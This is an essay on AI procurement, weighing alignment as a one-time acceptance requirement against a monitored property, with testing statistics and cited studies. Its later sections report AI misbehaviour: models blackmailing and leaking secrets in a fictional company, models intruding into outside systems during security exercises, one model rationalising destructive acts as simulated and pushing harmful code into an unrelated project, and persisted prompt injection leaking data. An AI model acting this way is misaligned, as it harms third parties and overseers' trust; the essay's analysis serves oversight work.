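# AI alignment in procurement: a requirement met once at purchase or a property monitored after deployment

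## The two views and the background they need

AI alignment is the degree to which an AI system's behaviour fits the intentions and limits set by those entitled to set them. Procurement is the process of acquiring goods and services from outside suppliers. Many public bodies have to buy AI systems because they cannot build their own. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities, five of which had no capacity to develop AI tools themselves. A buyer that wants a system to behave as intended has to decide what to require. It can ask the supplier to show alignment once, before acceptance, or it can require that the system remain aligned, with fresh evidence, for as long as it is in use.

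In a hypothetical but typical case, a benefits office buys an assistant for three years. The assistant runs on a language model, a network trained on large amounts of text to produce text. It answers two million queries a month from claimants about eligibility, deadlines and documents, or 72 million over the contract. The office allows the assistant to explain the rules but not to decide claims. The assistant must pass anyone who reports having no money for food to a human caseworker and never give one claimant's details to another. The supplier runs everything on its own computers, and the office pays a monthly fee.

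### What the office is buying

Researchers define alignment in different ways. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) give a common definition: the process of making an AI's goals, values and behaviours consistent with what its creators or operators intend. They add that scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have, so most current research works with behaviour alone. This focus on behaviour suits a buyer, who cannot read the assistant's values and has to judge it by its answers.

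Even for behaviour, "aligned" is an incomplete description. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that the word needs a person or group for whom the system is aligned, a degree and a standard. A contract that says only that the benefits office's assistant "shall be aligned" leaves all three open. A claimant, the office and the supplier may want different things from the same answer. Ninety-nine correct answers in a hundred might be enough for questions about opening hours but would be far too few for appeal deadlines. The standard could be the statute or the office's own guidance, which may conflict.

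A buyer also needs to distinguish the model from the deployed system. The model is the trained network, fixed by its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The deployed system is the model plus its instructions, tools, memory, filters and interface, working in a particular setting. For the benefits office, that means the written instructions, a search tool over the benefits rulebook, a filter for personal data, the chat window, and the claimants who type into it. A bank could use the same model in a quite different assistant. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) treats deployed behaviour as a function of the weights, the components around them and the context of use. Rewriting the assistant's instructions can therefore change what claimants read even if the weights stay the same.

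### The stages of a purchase

A formal purchase begins when the buyer states what the assistant must do, for whom, and within which limits. The buyer then invites offers, often through a request for proposals, a document that sets out these needs and asks suppliers to respond in detail. Next, the buyer compares and tests the offers. In one city that Johnson and colleagues describe, a panel of ten employees scored each proposal from 1 to 15 on several criteria, then met to pick the top three suppliers for live demonstrations. At the award stage, the buyer chooses a supplier and the two sign a contract. The remaining stages are acceptance, operation and, near the end of the term, a decision to renew or close the contract.

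Real purchases often depart from this order. The cities in that study had to sign a contract before they could access systems behind a supplier's paywall, so their own testing could be limited to watching a demonstration. Many AI tools bypassed most of the stages because they were free, cheap enough for an employee to buy on a purchasing card, or available under a contract that another government had already negotiated.

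The two views divide over the acceptance stage. In US federal purchasing, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 46.1* (2026) defines acceptance as the act by which an authorised official takes ownership of identified supplies, or approves specific services, as performance of the contract. Under the regulation's standard clause for fixed-price supplies, acceptance is conclusive except for latent defects, fraud, and gross mistakes that amount to fraud. *Latent Defects*, by the law firm Cohen Seglias, explains that a latent defect is one that existed at acceptance but that a reasonable inspection would not have found. These terms apply unless the parties agree otherwise.

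### The two views, stated exactly

Let t0 be the time when the buyer accepts the system and T the end of the contract, which for the benefits office is 36 months later. Let a(t) be how aligned the system is at time t, measured against a standard the parties have agreed on, and let a* be the lowest level of alignment the buyer will tolerate.

On the first view, alignment is a one-time requirement. A system that passes the agreed check at t0 meets the requirement for the whole term from t0 to T. If a(t) later falls below a*, the buyer may choose another supplier next time, but nobody has broken the requirement.

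On the second view, alignment is a continuing requirement. It has two parts:

- a(t) must be at least a* at every moment from t0 to T;
- the evidence for this must be renewed, so that it is never older than an agreed interval, such as three months.

An assistant can meet the condition on behaviour without meeting the condition on evidence, for example if it behaves perfectly for a year but nobody checks it.

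Suppose that in month 14 the supplier switches to a newer model, and the assistant starts telling some claimants that they have longer to appeal than they do. On the one-time view, the check at acceptance still satisfies the requirement. The exception for latent defects does not help the office, since the fault did not exist at acceptance. On the continuing view, the requirement is broken from the first wrong answer, even if nobody has noticed. The office might not notice right away, because with checks every three months, the assistant could handle up to six million queries before the next one.

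A defender of the one-time view can accept that an AI system's behaviour will change and still hold that the buyer should carry that risk after acceptance, as the buyer of a lorry carries the risk of wear. A supplier can price a duty that ends on a known date, and neither side has to argue two years later about whose conduct caused a fault. A duty that runs to month 36 costs the supplier more, and the buyer will probably pay for it.

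### Four questions inside the dispute

Arguments between the two views tend to run four questions together: when the property must hold, when someone gathers evidence about it, who bears the duty, and what follows a failure. An answer to one does not fix the others. The benefits office could sign any of these arrangements:

| Arrangement | When alignment must hold | When evidence is gathered | Who bears the duty | What follows a failure |
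|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test only | At acceptance | Before acceptance | Supplier, until acceptance | The office rejects the system; later failures have no remedy |
| Lasting warranty, no monitoring | Whole term | Before acceptance, then only after a complaint | Supplier | Correction or refund, if the office can prove the breach |
| Monitoring, no lasting promise | At acceptance | Throughout use | Office | The office restricts the assistant or declines to renew |
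| Monitored warranty | Whole term | Before acceptance and every quarter | Supplier for behaviour, office for testing | Return to an earlier version, fee reductions or termination |

The lasting warranty with no monitoring resembles the continuing view on paper. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) advises customers to ask for a warranty that an AI tool's outputs will be accurate and free of known biases. If the warranty runs for the term, it still binds the supplier in month 30. But a claimant who receives a wrong deadline may lose the appeal without ever learning that the deadline was wrong, and the office would not know that it had a good claim against the supplier.

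The opposite also happens. A city employee told Johnson and colleagues about a gunshot-detection system whose supplier neither shared evaluations of its performance nor advised the city on how to assess it. City staff devised their own metrics and monitored the system, so their continuing evidence came from their own work rather than from any duty the supplier performed.

Even buyers disagree about who should do this work. Four of the 19 interviewees had evaluated systems on their own, while seven thought that monitoring and audits were the supplier's job. It may be impossible to divide the work cleanly, because the supplier can see the model and its updates, while the office can see its claimants and the benefit rules. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, suggests that monitoring a third party's system may need closer coordination between the two. For example,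 if the benefit rules change in April, the assistant may keep giving the old ones even though the supplier has changed nothing. A contract that makes the supplier answerable for alignment therefore still has to specify who is responsible for passing on rule changes.

### Products, services and purchasing habits

The cities in the study by Johnson and colleagues bought AI through the same procedures that cover pencils and school buses. Those procedures suit products that the supplier can't alter after delivery. A pencil that passes inspection on Monday will be the same on Friday. An office that receives a model's weights and runs them on its own machines is in a somewhat similar position, at least for the model itself.

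A hosted service is different because the office accepts only access to a system that the supplier keeps and maintains. The supplier can change the model, the filters or the default instructions without any visible change to the office's contract, login or invoice. It can reduce this problem by promising to keep one version running unchanged. Without such a promise, the acceptance record may describe a system that no longer exists.

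Purchasing law already provides for this. For orders of supplies from pre-negotiated federal schedules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation makes acceptance conclusive, with the usual exceptions. For services, it gives the buyer the right to inspect all of them under a quality assurance surveillance plan, which sets out how the buyer will check the work as it proceeds. If the assistant is bought as a service, approving its answers in September need not commit the buyer to accepting its answers in October. Most of the federal AI contracts that the US Government Accountability Office studied for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) were for services. So the legal categories are less of an obstacle than purchasing staff's habit of concentrating their effort before the contract is signed.

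Some AI arrives without an acceptance stage. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes how cheap purchases, subscriptions and donations bring AI features into existing systems without triggering a review. Johnson and colleagues heard of suppliers that added AI under existing contracts and would not let the city opt out; one city stopped paying for Zoom because its AI notetaker made staff uncomfortable. Because such features have no t0, there is no point at which to check a one-time requirement, and no record of how an accepted version behaved to serve as a baseline for a continuing one.

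### Where the one-time view survives

Few people defend the one-time view in its pure form, and official policy in the United States has moved away from it. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memorandum that binds most federal agencies, told them to test AI systems before award as far as practicable. It also required contract terms that let an agency evaluate a system regularly during use, for example every quarter, on test data that the supplier cannot see. Writers on procurement also favor repeated review. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes that cities treat AI models in public spaces as infrastructure that needs versions, periodic review and conditions for shutting it down. National Law Review advises customers to repeat their risk assessment at least once a year, and warns that contractual protections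 can "atrophy" after signature.

Practice is different, as vendor questionnaires show. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, publishes a FactSheet of 23 open questions for AI suppliers. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed copies. In 21 of them the supplier reported no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a metric without giving a number. The coalition's own review looked mainly at whether the form was complete and left each government to judge the answers. Some of the people the researchers interviewed did use the form to start a longer exchange with the supplier and revised it during pilots, but a completed form does not ensure that this happens. If the benefits office files its copy when it signs the contract and never opens it again, it has adopted the one-time view without deciding to, and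 on weaker evidence than an acceptance test would have given.

Contracts can follow the same pattern. The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied often did not renegotiate their contracts, and suppliers often provided no performance evaluations after deployment. Three employees regretted the terms they had agreed to only when harms appeared in use.

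## What is aligned: the model, the deployed system or its relation to users

A supplier bidding for the benefits office's contract may attach a certificate that a laboratory issued after testing the model for alignment. If alignment is a property of the model alone, the certificate holds wherever the model is used, and the office can rely on it much as it relies on the safety mark on a kettle. If alignment is a property of the model together with its instructions, tools and users, the laboratory has tested only one part, and the office still needs evidence about the rest.

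### The formula and the two clinics

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue for the second position with a formula:

B = f(M, S, C)

B is the deployed system's behaviour, M is the model's weights, S is the scaffold (the instructions, tools and other components around the model) and C is the context (the users, the task and the oversight arrangements). The formula does not specify how M, S and C combine.

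Suppose two clinics use the same model to help with decisions about medicines. The first clinic's system passes each question to the model and returns the first answer. The second uses a scaffold that makes the model collect the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. When someone asks whether two drugs interact, the first system answers and the second asks for the missing details. Both systems use the same weights, so testing the weights alone cannot show how a deployed system will behave.

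The argument is valid if S and C vary and affect behaviour, a condition the paper states. But a model test that cannot determine deployed behaviour exactly may still predict it well. If no scaffold or context that the office would consider changes a score by more than two points, a model that scores 95 in the laboratory will score between 93 and 97 in the office. The certificate's value therefore depends on how much S and C affect the score.

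### Four levels of evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues sort evidence about alignment into four levels. For the benefits office they would look like this:

- **Model:** a report on how the supplier trained the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.
- **Response:** the model's score on a fixed list of questions about benefits.
- **Interaction:** transcripts showing whether the assistant asks for missing facts, remembers them and corrects misunderstandings over several turns.
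- **Deployment:** records of whether claimants with no money for food reached a caseworker, under the office's real rules and staffing.

The study then audited benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Two outside coders scored ten alignment benchmarks, and an eleventh that tests automated judges, on eight aspects of interaction. They agreed on 81 of 88 scores. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.85. Five more benchmarks brought the total to 16 and the overall kappa to 0.87. None of the 16 measured verification support, or whether a system helps the user check its answer, for example by citing a source or stating its assumptions. Only one gave even partial credit for letting users steer how the model reaches an answer.

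This gap matters to a claimant who has read an appeal deadline and can't check it. The authors concede that their list of eight aspects comes largely from research on human-computer interaction, and that a list from another field would expose different gaps. This kind of audit also can't show that the missing measurements would have changed anyone's conclusions.

Their second study addresses that. They gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical questions under each of four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts. Twelve of the questions left out information needed for a good answer. Two coders scored each transcript from 0 to 2 without knowing which instructions the model had received. The table gives the average scores for verification support on the 12 incomplete questions.

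| Model | Plain chatbot | Clarify first | Propose a plan and wait | Help the user check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

One change of instructions raised Claude's score from 0.42 to the maximum. The same change did not affect GPT-4o's score, and Llama's differences were not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that a scaffold can greatly change a model's score, although for GPT-4o a test with plain instructions would have correctly predicted the other three results. Each average came from only 12 transcripts, so the study could also have missed smaller effects.

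The Claude result is evidence against the authors' own proposed rule that evidence from one level sets an upper bound on claims at higher levels, because Claude's score with plain instructions was not its maximum. A buyer who rejected every model with a poor laboratory score might miss one that would do well with better instructions.

### How much the scaffold and the context matter

Results from a much larger experiment were more mixed. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran 60,112 scored evaluations of six leading models, each used directly and through three scaffolds. On average, two of the scaffolds changed measured safety by less than two percentage points. The third, map-reduce, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, sends them to the model in separate calls and then combines the answers.

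Some of that fall may come from the measurement. The map-reduce scaffold passed on multiple-choice questions without their answer options, and Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions could by itself move scores by about 5 to 20 points. The effect of a scaffold also varied widely between models. On questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An office that knew only a scaffold's average effect could misjudge the effect on its own model in either direction.

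Overall, the scaffold explained just 0.5% of the variation in Gringras's results. This supports the portable certificate less strongly than it seems to, because such shares depend on what the researcher chose to vary. *EigenBench* (2025) combined five models with five personas, including a utilitarian and a Taoist one, and found that the persona explained 79% of the variation in scores for value alignment. Personas that different were bound to have a large effect. The share also depends on the property measured. Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, attributed 36% of the variation in originality to the prompt, but only 4% of the variation in how much the models produced.

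There is less evidence on context, since Vishwarupe and colleagues never varied C. *PTCBENCH* (2026) placed AI systems in different imagined locations and measured changes in their personality traits. The traits of bare models changed within limits, while the agent framework AutoGen showed large drops in conscientiousness. Personality scores only loosely indicate alignment. A 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is more relevant. The researchers gave models control of email in a fictional company whose plans conflicted with the models' goals. In some cases, models from every developer tested resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets, although they had scored well on ordinary safety evaluations.

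Whether a behaviour counts as aligned depends partly on its context. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of phishing emails. The email may be an ordinary message asking someone to open a link before a deadline, while the harm lies in the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. Similarly, the sentence "you have 30 days to appeal" may be right for one benefits office and wrong for another. Judging whether a system is aligned therefore requires knowing the rules and purposes of the place where it is used, even with a perfect record of what it does.

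### Can the buyer fix the configuration?

A defender of the one-time requirement can agree with all this and propose that the office freeze the model version, instructions, tools and filters, then test and accept the whole assembly. Engineers call this configuration control. It is compatible with the formula, under which a test of M is insufficient unless S and C are fixed or irrelevant.

The remedy largely works for the scaffold, provided the supplier can keep every component unchanged and agrees to do so. Context is harder to hold constant, so safety engineers state the conditions under which their assessment holds. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle assessed for a particular road layout, speed limit and range of weather. The benefits office could likewise limit its assistant to three benefits, two languages and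 hours when caseworkers are on duty, but it could not control who writes in or what they ask.

The office would end up with a conditional certificate, covering this model in this scaffold for these uses. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend that all alignment claims take a similar form, stating that a model, under a named scaffold and in a named context, gets a certain score on certain dimensions. This strengthens the one-time view because it establishes exactly what the office accepted. But the certificate would not cover other systems, so a bank that uses the same model in its own assistant would have to test again.

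### Do trained dispositions carry over?

Another reply is that training can give a model stable dispositions that persist in any scaffold. The best evidence for this comes from Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They trained four models to be cautious with money and other resources, using a written description of a risk-averse character and open-ended situations. They then changed the form of the decision, for instance by placing it within a longer task or requiring the model to act through a software tool. On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of cases on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the standard test questions. On the two Gemma models, the directly trained versions did as well or better. One Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down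 gambles it should have taken.

Buyers care more about whether a model refuses harmful requests, and this behavior carries over less well from chat to tool use. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched requests, first as plain chat and then with tools, such as one for changing a student's grade. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. The lowest figure makes Command R look safer than it is, because the model made tool calls on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The prompts in the tool version also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting, and all five models are well behind today's best. Still, a buyer relying on the chat test would have been wrong about many of the models' actions with tools.

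Adding explicit safety reminders to the system instructions reduced the failure rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen. A model's trained dispositions and the system around it can thus support each other, and a purchasing office would have to test them together to know how well.

Cullen (2024) argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the level of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions to their own rule, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. If a supplier trains a model to refuse requests for such images, buyers don't each have to build that refusal themselves. But a safeguard that is best applied in the model may also need checking elsewhere. The carry-over reply shows that model-level evidence deserves weight, more for some dispositions than others,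 but it does not show that the office can skip testing its own assistant.

### Alignment as a two-way relation

So far, users have been part of the system's context. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) give them a larger role in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. After reviewing more than 400 papers, the researchers divide alignment into two connected processes. One fits AI to people by building human goals and values into it. The other fits people to AI by helping them understand, criticise, work with and adapt to it. The researchers criticise earlier work for often treating alignment as static, when people's aims change as they use the technology.

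On this view, the office could buy a well-behaved assistant and still have poor alignment, for example if caseworkers stopped reading its summaries critically. Involving users in the design may not prevent this. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) studied agents meant to answer as particular people would, and found that how well they matched those people varied widely between people and between scenarios. The match tended to be better where people gave similar answers anyway, so some of it owed little to the description of the individual. According to the paper's title, taking part in the design may lead to overtrust.

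Requiring a supplier to guarantee this relation is a problem because people can adapt to a bad system. If claimants learn to avoid complicated questions because the assistant handles them badly, complaints will fall and the relation will seem to improve, though the assistant is no better. It seems wiser to keep the office's intentions as the standard and make the office responsible for users' understanding too, since training caseworkers is mostly up to the office rather than the supplier.

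### Systems that remember

A scaffold with lasting memory changes in use even when it is frozen, contrary to what configuration control assumes. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Always-On Agents* that designers usually reason about one task at a time, and consider an agent well behaved if the current request is clean and the current tool calls are authorised. This works when the system starts each task afresh. But an agent that keeps preferences, permissions and unfinished commitments can pass the same check and still act wrongly, because an old summary outweighs new evidence or an old credential grants access that the user meant to end.

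If the benefits assistant kept notes on claimants, two offices that installed identical copies on the same day would soon have different systems. A certificate could still cover the rules for what the assistant may store, who may use that information, how to trace its source and how to remove it, but not the notes themselves, which would not exist when the certificate was issued. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on such systems and found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on governing or deleting it.

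*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) concludes that when a system carries its state from one task to the next, alignment becomes a property of that continuing system. The related risks arise even if the weights never change, because the agent gathers memories and alters the surroundings that supply its later inputs. In Shkolnikov's experiment, controllers with at most 20 parameters steered a simulated body in a virtual dish, and those that kept the body near food lasted longer and left more copies. In one world, the population settled on a constant backward push that exploited the simulation's physics, instead of steering by its sensors. This shows that selection can preserve a strategy nobody intended, but the experiment did not test a language model with memory, and Shkolnikov says that the full design remains untested. For real products, the claim rests on the argument about memory, which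 is persuasive for an assistant that keeps notes but has little force for one that erases everything after each conversation.

### Accuracy, reliability, security and legal compliance

A contract may promise several things that resemble alignment, and a supplier can keep one promise while breaking another.

**Accuracy** is how often a system's answers are correct. If success at programming tasks is a guide, a model's accuracy seems to carry over to systems built on it better than its alignment does. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, compared coding agents on two benchmarks and attributed 81% and 88% of the variation in ability to the model, against 14% and 8% to the scaffold. In a smaller demonstration, Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, built 17 characters on one model with the same tools and memory settings. All of them answered the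 factual questions correctly, but their advice differed. For example, a sceptical character told a user to document evidence before complaining about a coworker, and an earnest one did not.

An honest mistake about an appeal deadline is hard to classify. If alignment means having the right goals, an assistant that misreads the rulebook while trying to help is aligned but inaccurate. If it means behaving as the office intended, the mistake is also a failure of alignment. The second definition suits a buyer better, though a supplier could reasonably argue for the first. The office can avoid this dispute by listing correct deadlines among its requirements. It also needs to look beyond average performance, because stress tests in *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) found that systems with equal predictive performance differed sharply in rare, serious cases. An error rate of 1% would mean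 20,000 wrong answers a month for the office, and that rate would not show how many of them went to claimants who can't buy food.

**Reliability** means performing in the same way each time. A system can be reliably wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of one that consistently remembers a false inference. Reliability is harder to judge when two claimants ask the same question about a missed payment and one of them has just lost a husband. Brennan and Cheong distinguish consistency from invariance, and would expect a warm agent to respond differently to a grieving user. A test that marked down every difference would penalise the assistant for doing what the office wants. The payment date should be the same in both replies, but the tone and the offer of a caseworker may differ.

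**Security** concerns resistance to attack. Suppose someone uploads a document with a hidden instruction, the assistant saves it to memory, and three weeks later it sends another claimant's details to a stranger. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes how injected text can persist across sessions. The cause is a security failure, but the result is also an alignment failure because the assistant acted outside the office's limits. A contract that covers security and alignment under separate warranties should therefore specify which one applies in such cases. Otherwise, each warranty may exclude the failure on the grounds that the other covers it.

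An assistant can fail to comply with the law while still giving exactly the answers the office wants. A claimant with a legal right to deletion asks the office to erase a medical history. The assistant deletes the original record, but a summary made from it survives and keeps improving the advice. Ding and colleagues count such incomplete deletions among the problems of lasting memory. Whether this is also misalignment depends on whether the office intends to obey the law in full, and a public body can hardly say that it doesn't. Testing only the assistant's behaviour would miss the failure, so the office would have to inspect what the system stores.

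## What a test before purchase can establish

A buyer can test the whole assistant in the setting where it will work and make the purchase depend on the result. Such a test is a gate, meaning that a system that fails it is rejected. The benefits office, for example, might require each bidder's assistant to answer 3,000 questions without breaking any of the office's limits.

### The case for a gate

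Some of the harm that the assistant could do is permanent. If it shows one claimant's medical details to another, the office cannot undo the disclosure. Monitoring finds such failures only after they happen, so only evidence gathered before use can protect the first person a system would harm. Sometimes a failure is found long afterwards. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models got into outside organisations' real systems during security exercises. One of the four happened in January, and the company found it in August.

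The office's bargaining power is also greatest before it signs. While three suppliers want the contract, a supplier that refuses to correct a fault can lose it. A year later, caseworkers have learned the product, claimants are used to it, and replacing it means another tender. Some city employees in Johnson and colleagues' study regretted their terms only when harms appeared, after they had given up that power. The argument is weaker for small buyers, because a town that takes a standard subscription, or has to sign before it can try the product, may never have had much bargaining power.

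A test before purchase lets the office compare bidders on equal terms, with the same questions, markers and pass mark. After the award, only the winner's assistant answers claimants, so nobody learns how the others would have done. The office needs a manageable number of questions, about 2,300 per bidder, to have an 80% chance of telling an assistant that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 2%, at the usual 5% significance level.

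A clear pass also gives legal certainty. An official who published the pass mark in advance can defend the award to losing bidders and auditors, and the supplier knows the day it met the requirement. Under a continuing standard, the two sides may argue in month 20 about whether a wrong answer came from the model or from a rule change the office forgot to tell the supplier about.

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) proposes that the US military treat alignment as a requirement that a system must meet before purchase. The paper would extend Technology Readiness Levels, a nine-step scale that runs from basic principles to a system proven in operation, by adding five criteria, each with a minimum standard. The first is alignment, and the others are justified confidence (enough test evidence to warrant trust), governance, data, and the readiness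 of the people who will use the system. An AI that controls a loitering munition, a weapon that circles while it looks for a target, would have to respect no-strike zones and ceasefires. Testers would try to provoke forbidden actions, and a system that produced one would fail.

Browne and Bailey admit that complete assurance of alignment is "arguably impossible", especially in an open-ended environment. They therefore suggest a threshold, such as no violation of certain constraints in extensive testing, but do not say how many tests count as extensive. They also call for monitoring after deployment, as part of their governance criterion, because a system that was ready when deployed may not stay ready.

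The four reasons for a gate don't rule out testing again later. They justify a one-time requirement only if the buyer also believes that a pass is good evidence about the years that follow, and whether it is can partly be calculated.

### The rule of three

Suppose that the assistant breaks one of the office's limits with probability p on each query. If the tests are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

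(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If an assistant passes all 3,000 test questions, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At two million queries a month, the test therefore can't rule out up to 2,000 failures a month, or 72,000 over the contract. The office should not expect that many, since the true rate may be zero.

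To lower the bound to one expected failure a month, the office must show that p is at most one in two million. That takes about six million tests without a failure, as many queries as the live service handles in three months. The table shows what a test with no failures would establish at several sizes, and how often a bad assistant and a slightly faulty one would pass. The slightly faulty one, which fails once in 100,000 queries, would still fail 20 times a month.

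| Clean tests | Upper bound on failures a month | Chance that an assistant failing 1 query in 100 passes | Chance that an assistant failing 1 query in 100,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20,000 | 5% | 99.7% |
| 3,000 | 2,000 | Almost zero | 97% |
| 30,000 | 200 | Almost zero | 74% |
| 300,000 | 20 | Almost zero | 5% |
| 6,000,000 | 1 | Almost zero | Almost zero |

Running six million queries is easier than marking the answers. At a minute each, 3,000 answers take one person 50 hours, while six million take 100,000 hours, or more than 50 years of full-time work. The office would need a model to mark them, and models make mistakes. If the model misses one failure in ten, the upper bound on the failure rate rises by about a ninth. Anthropic relied heavily on model graders in its assessment and could not check all of their verdicts by hand.

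The office can learn much more by choosing its test questions. Suppose one query in 1,000, or 2,000 a month, comes from somebody with no money for food. If all 3,000 tests use such queries, a clean result limits the failures among them to 0.1%, or two a month. A random mix of 3,000 queries would include only about three of them. Targeting is probably the best answer that supporters of a one-time test can give to its statistical limits, but it works only for dangers that somebody at the office has thought of.

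### Forecasting failures that the sample does not contain

A pass or fail result does not show how close the assistant came to failing. It may answer two questions correctly and yet have come much closer to a wrong answer on one of them. To measure this difference, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate an elicitation probability for each test query, which is the chance that the query would produce the unwanted behaviour if asked again. They sample many answers or calculate the probability that the model assigns to a particular bad one.

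The largest of these probabilities tends to grow predictably as the sample grows, so the researchers fit a trend to the highest probabilities in a small sample and extend it. If the worst query among 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a privacy breach, and the worst among 10,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance, extending the trend gives a one-in-1,000 chance for the worst among a million. The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as the researchers had tested, and for behaviours as different as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power.

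With a thousandfold extension, the office could use 3,000 test queries to make a forecast for three million, or about six weeks of use. This improves on the rule of three, but the supplier has to allow repeated sampling or reveal the model's probabilities. Because the method extends a trend within one kind of query, it can't forecast what happens when claimants start asking new kinds of questions.

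Mild misbehaviour seems to be a poorer guide to rare and serious failures. Anthropic studied biased reasoning, in which a model reasons around a rule or unwelcome evidence to reach a convenient conclusion. Late in training, mild forms appeared in 2.6% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.5% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. On 12 scenarios designed to provoke severe forms, however, Opus 4.6 was among the worst models tested and Mythos 5.1 among the best. The comparison is loose because the two models had trained on different mixes of tasks, but a buyer who had seen only the rates of mild forms would have expected the models to do about equally well.

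Another of the company's figures shows how easily a random sample can miss a warning sign. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, the model Claude Mythos 5 did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it on the grounds that its environment was simulated. A random sample of 3,000 episodes would have had a 47% chance of containing no such case. Most of the cases came from one group of tasks that involved using a computer's screen, so a tester who knew to focus on those tasks would have needed far fewer episodes to find one.

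### Whether the trials are independent and realistic

The rule of three holds only if each test is a separate chance to fail. An office that writes 30 versions of each of 100 questions has 3,000 tests. If all versions of a question pass or fail together, they count as only 100 tests, and the upper bound is 3%, or 60,000 failures a month. The incidents that Anthropic assessed show this kind of clustering. In four of the seven runs involved, the same model attacked the same target in the same exercise.

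Test questions also have to come from the same mix as real ones. Claimants misspell the names of benefits, paste in whole letters and mention the urgent problem in their tenth message. The position of an instruction can matter a great deal. Anthropic replayed parts of the incident involving Mythos 5 and inserted a reminder to leave alone any system that the task did not name. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came directly before its next action, and in 40% when three of its own turns came in between. If the office tests its privacy rule immediately after stating it, it may get a better result than claimants will get half an hour into a conversation.

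Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. None of its tests had given a model a security exercise with no permitted solution together with mixed signs about whether its surroundings were real. Anthropic then built tests of that kind, and Mythos 5, which had got through the earlier ones, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These rates probably overstate how often the failures would happen in ordinary use, since an automated auditor was trying to provoke them and nobody knows how often such conditions arise.

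A similar incident happened outside the company in July 2026, during a security test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates leading models. Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The system tested also differed from the one a buyer would receive. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off.

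Nine in 43 is a far higher rate than Anthropic found when it first searched its own records, which turned up six offending runs among about 141,000 security tests. The two counts cover different models and tasks, so they don't estimate the same rate, but they show that an average over many situations can hide a few in which failure is common.

The institute then examined whether better information would have stopped the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, started from the summary Mythos 5 had written of its own work just before the harmful step. They edited the summary to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator generated the results of the model's actions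 so that nothing reached the real internet. In parallel runs, the researchers asked the model about the maintainer instead of letting it continue.

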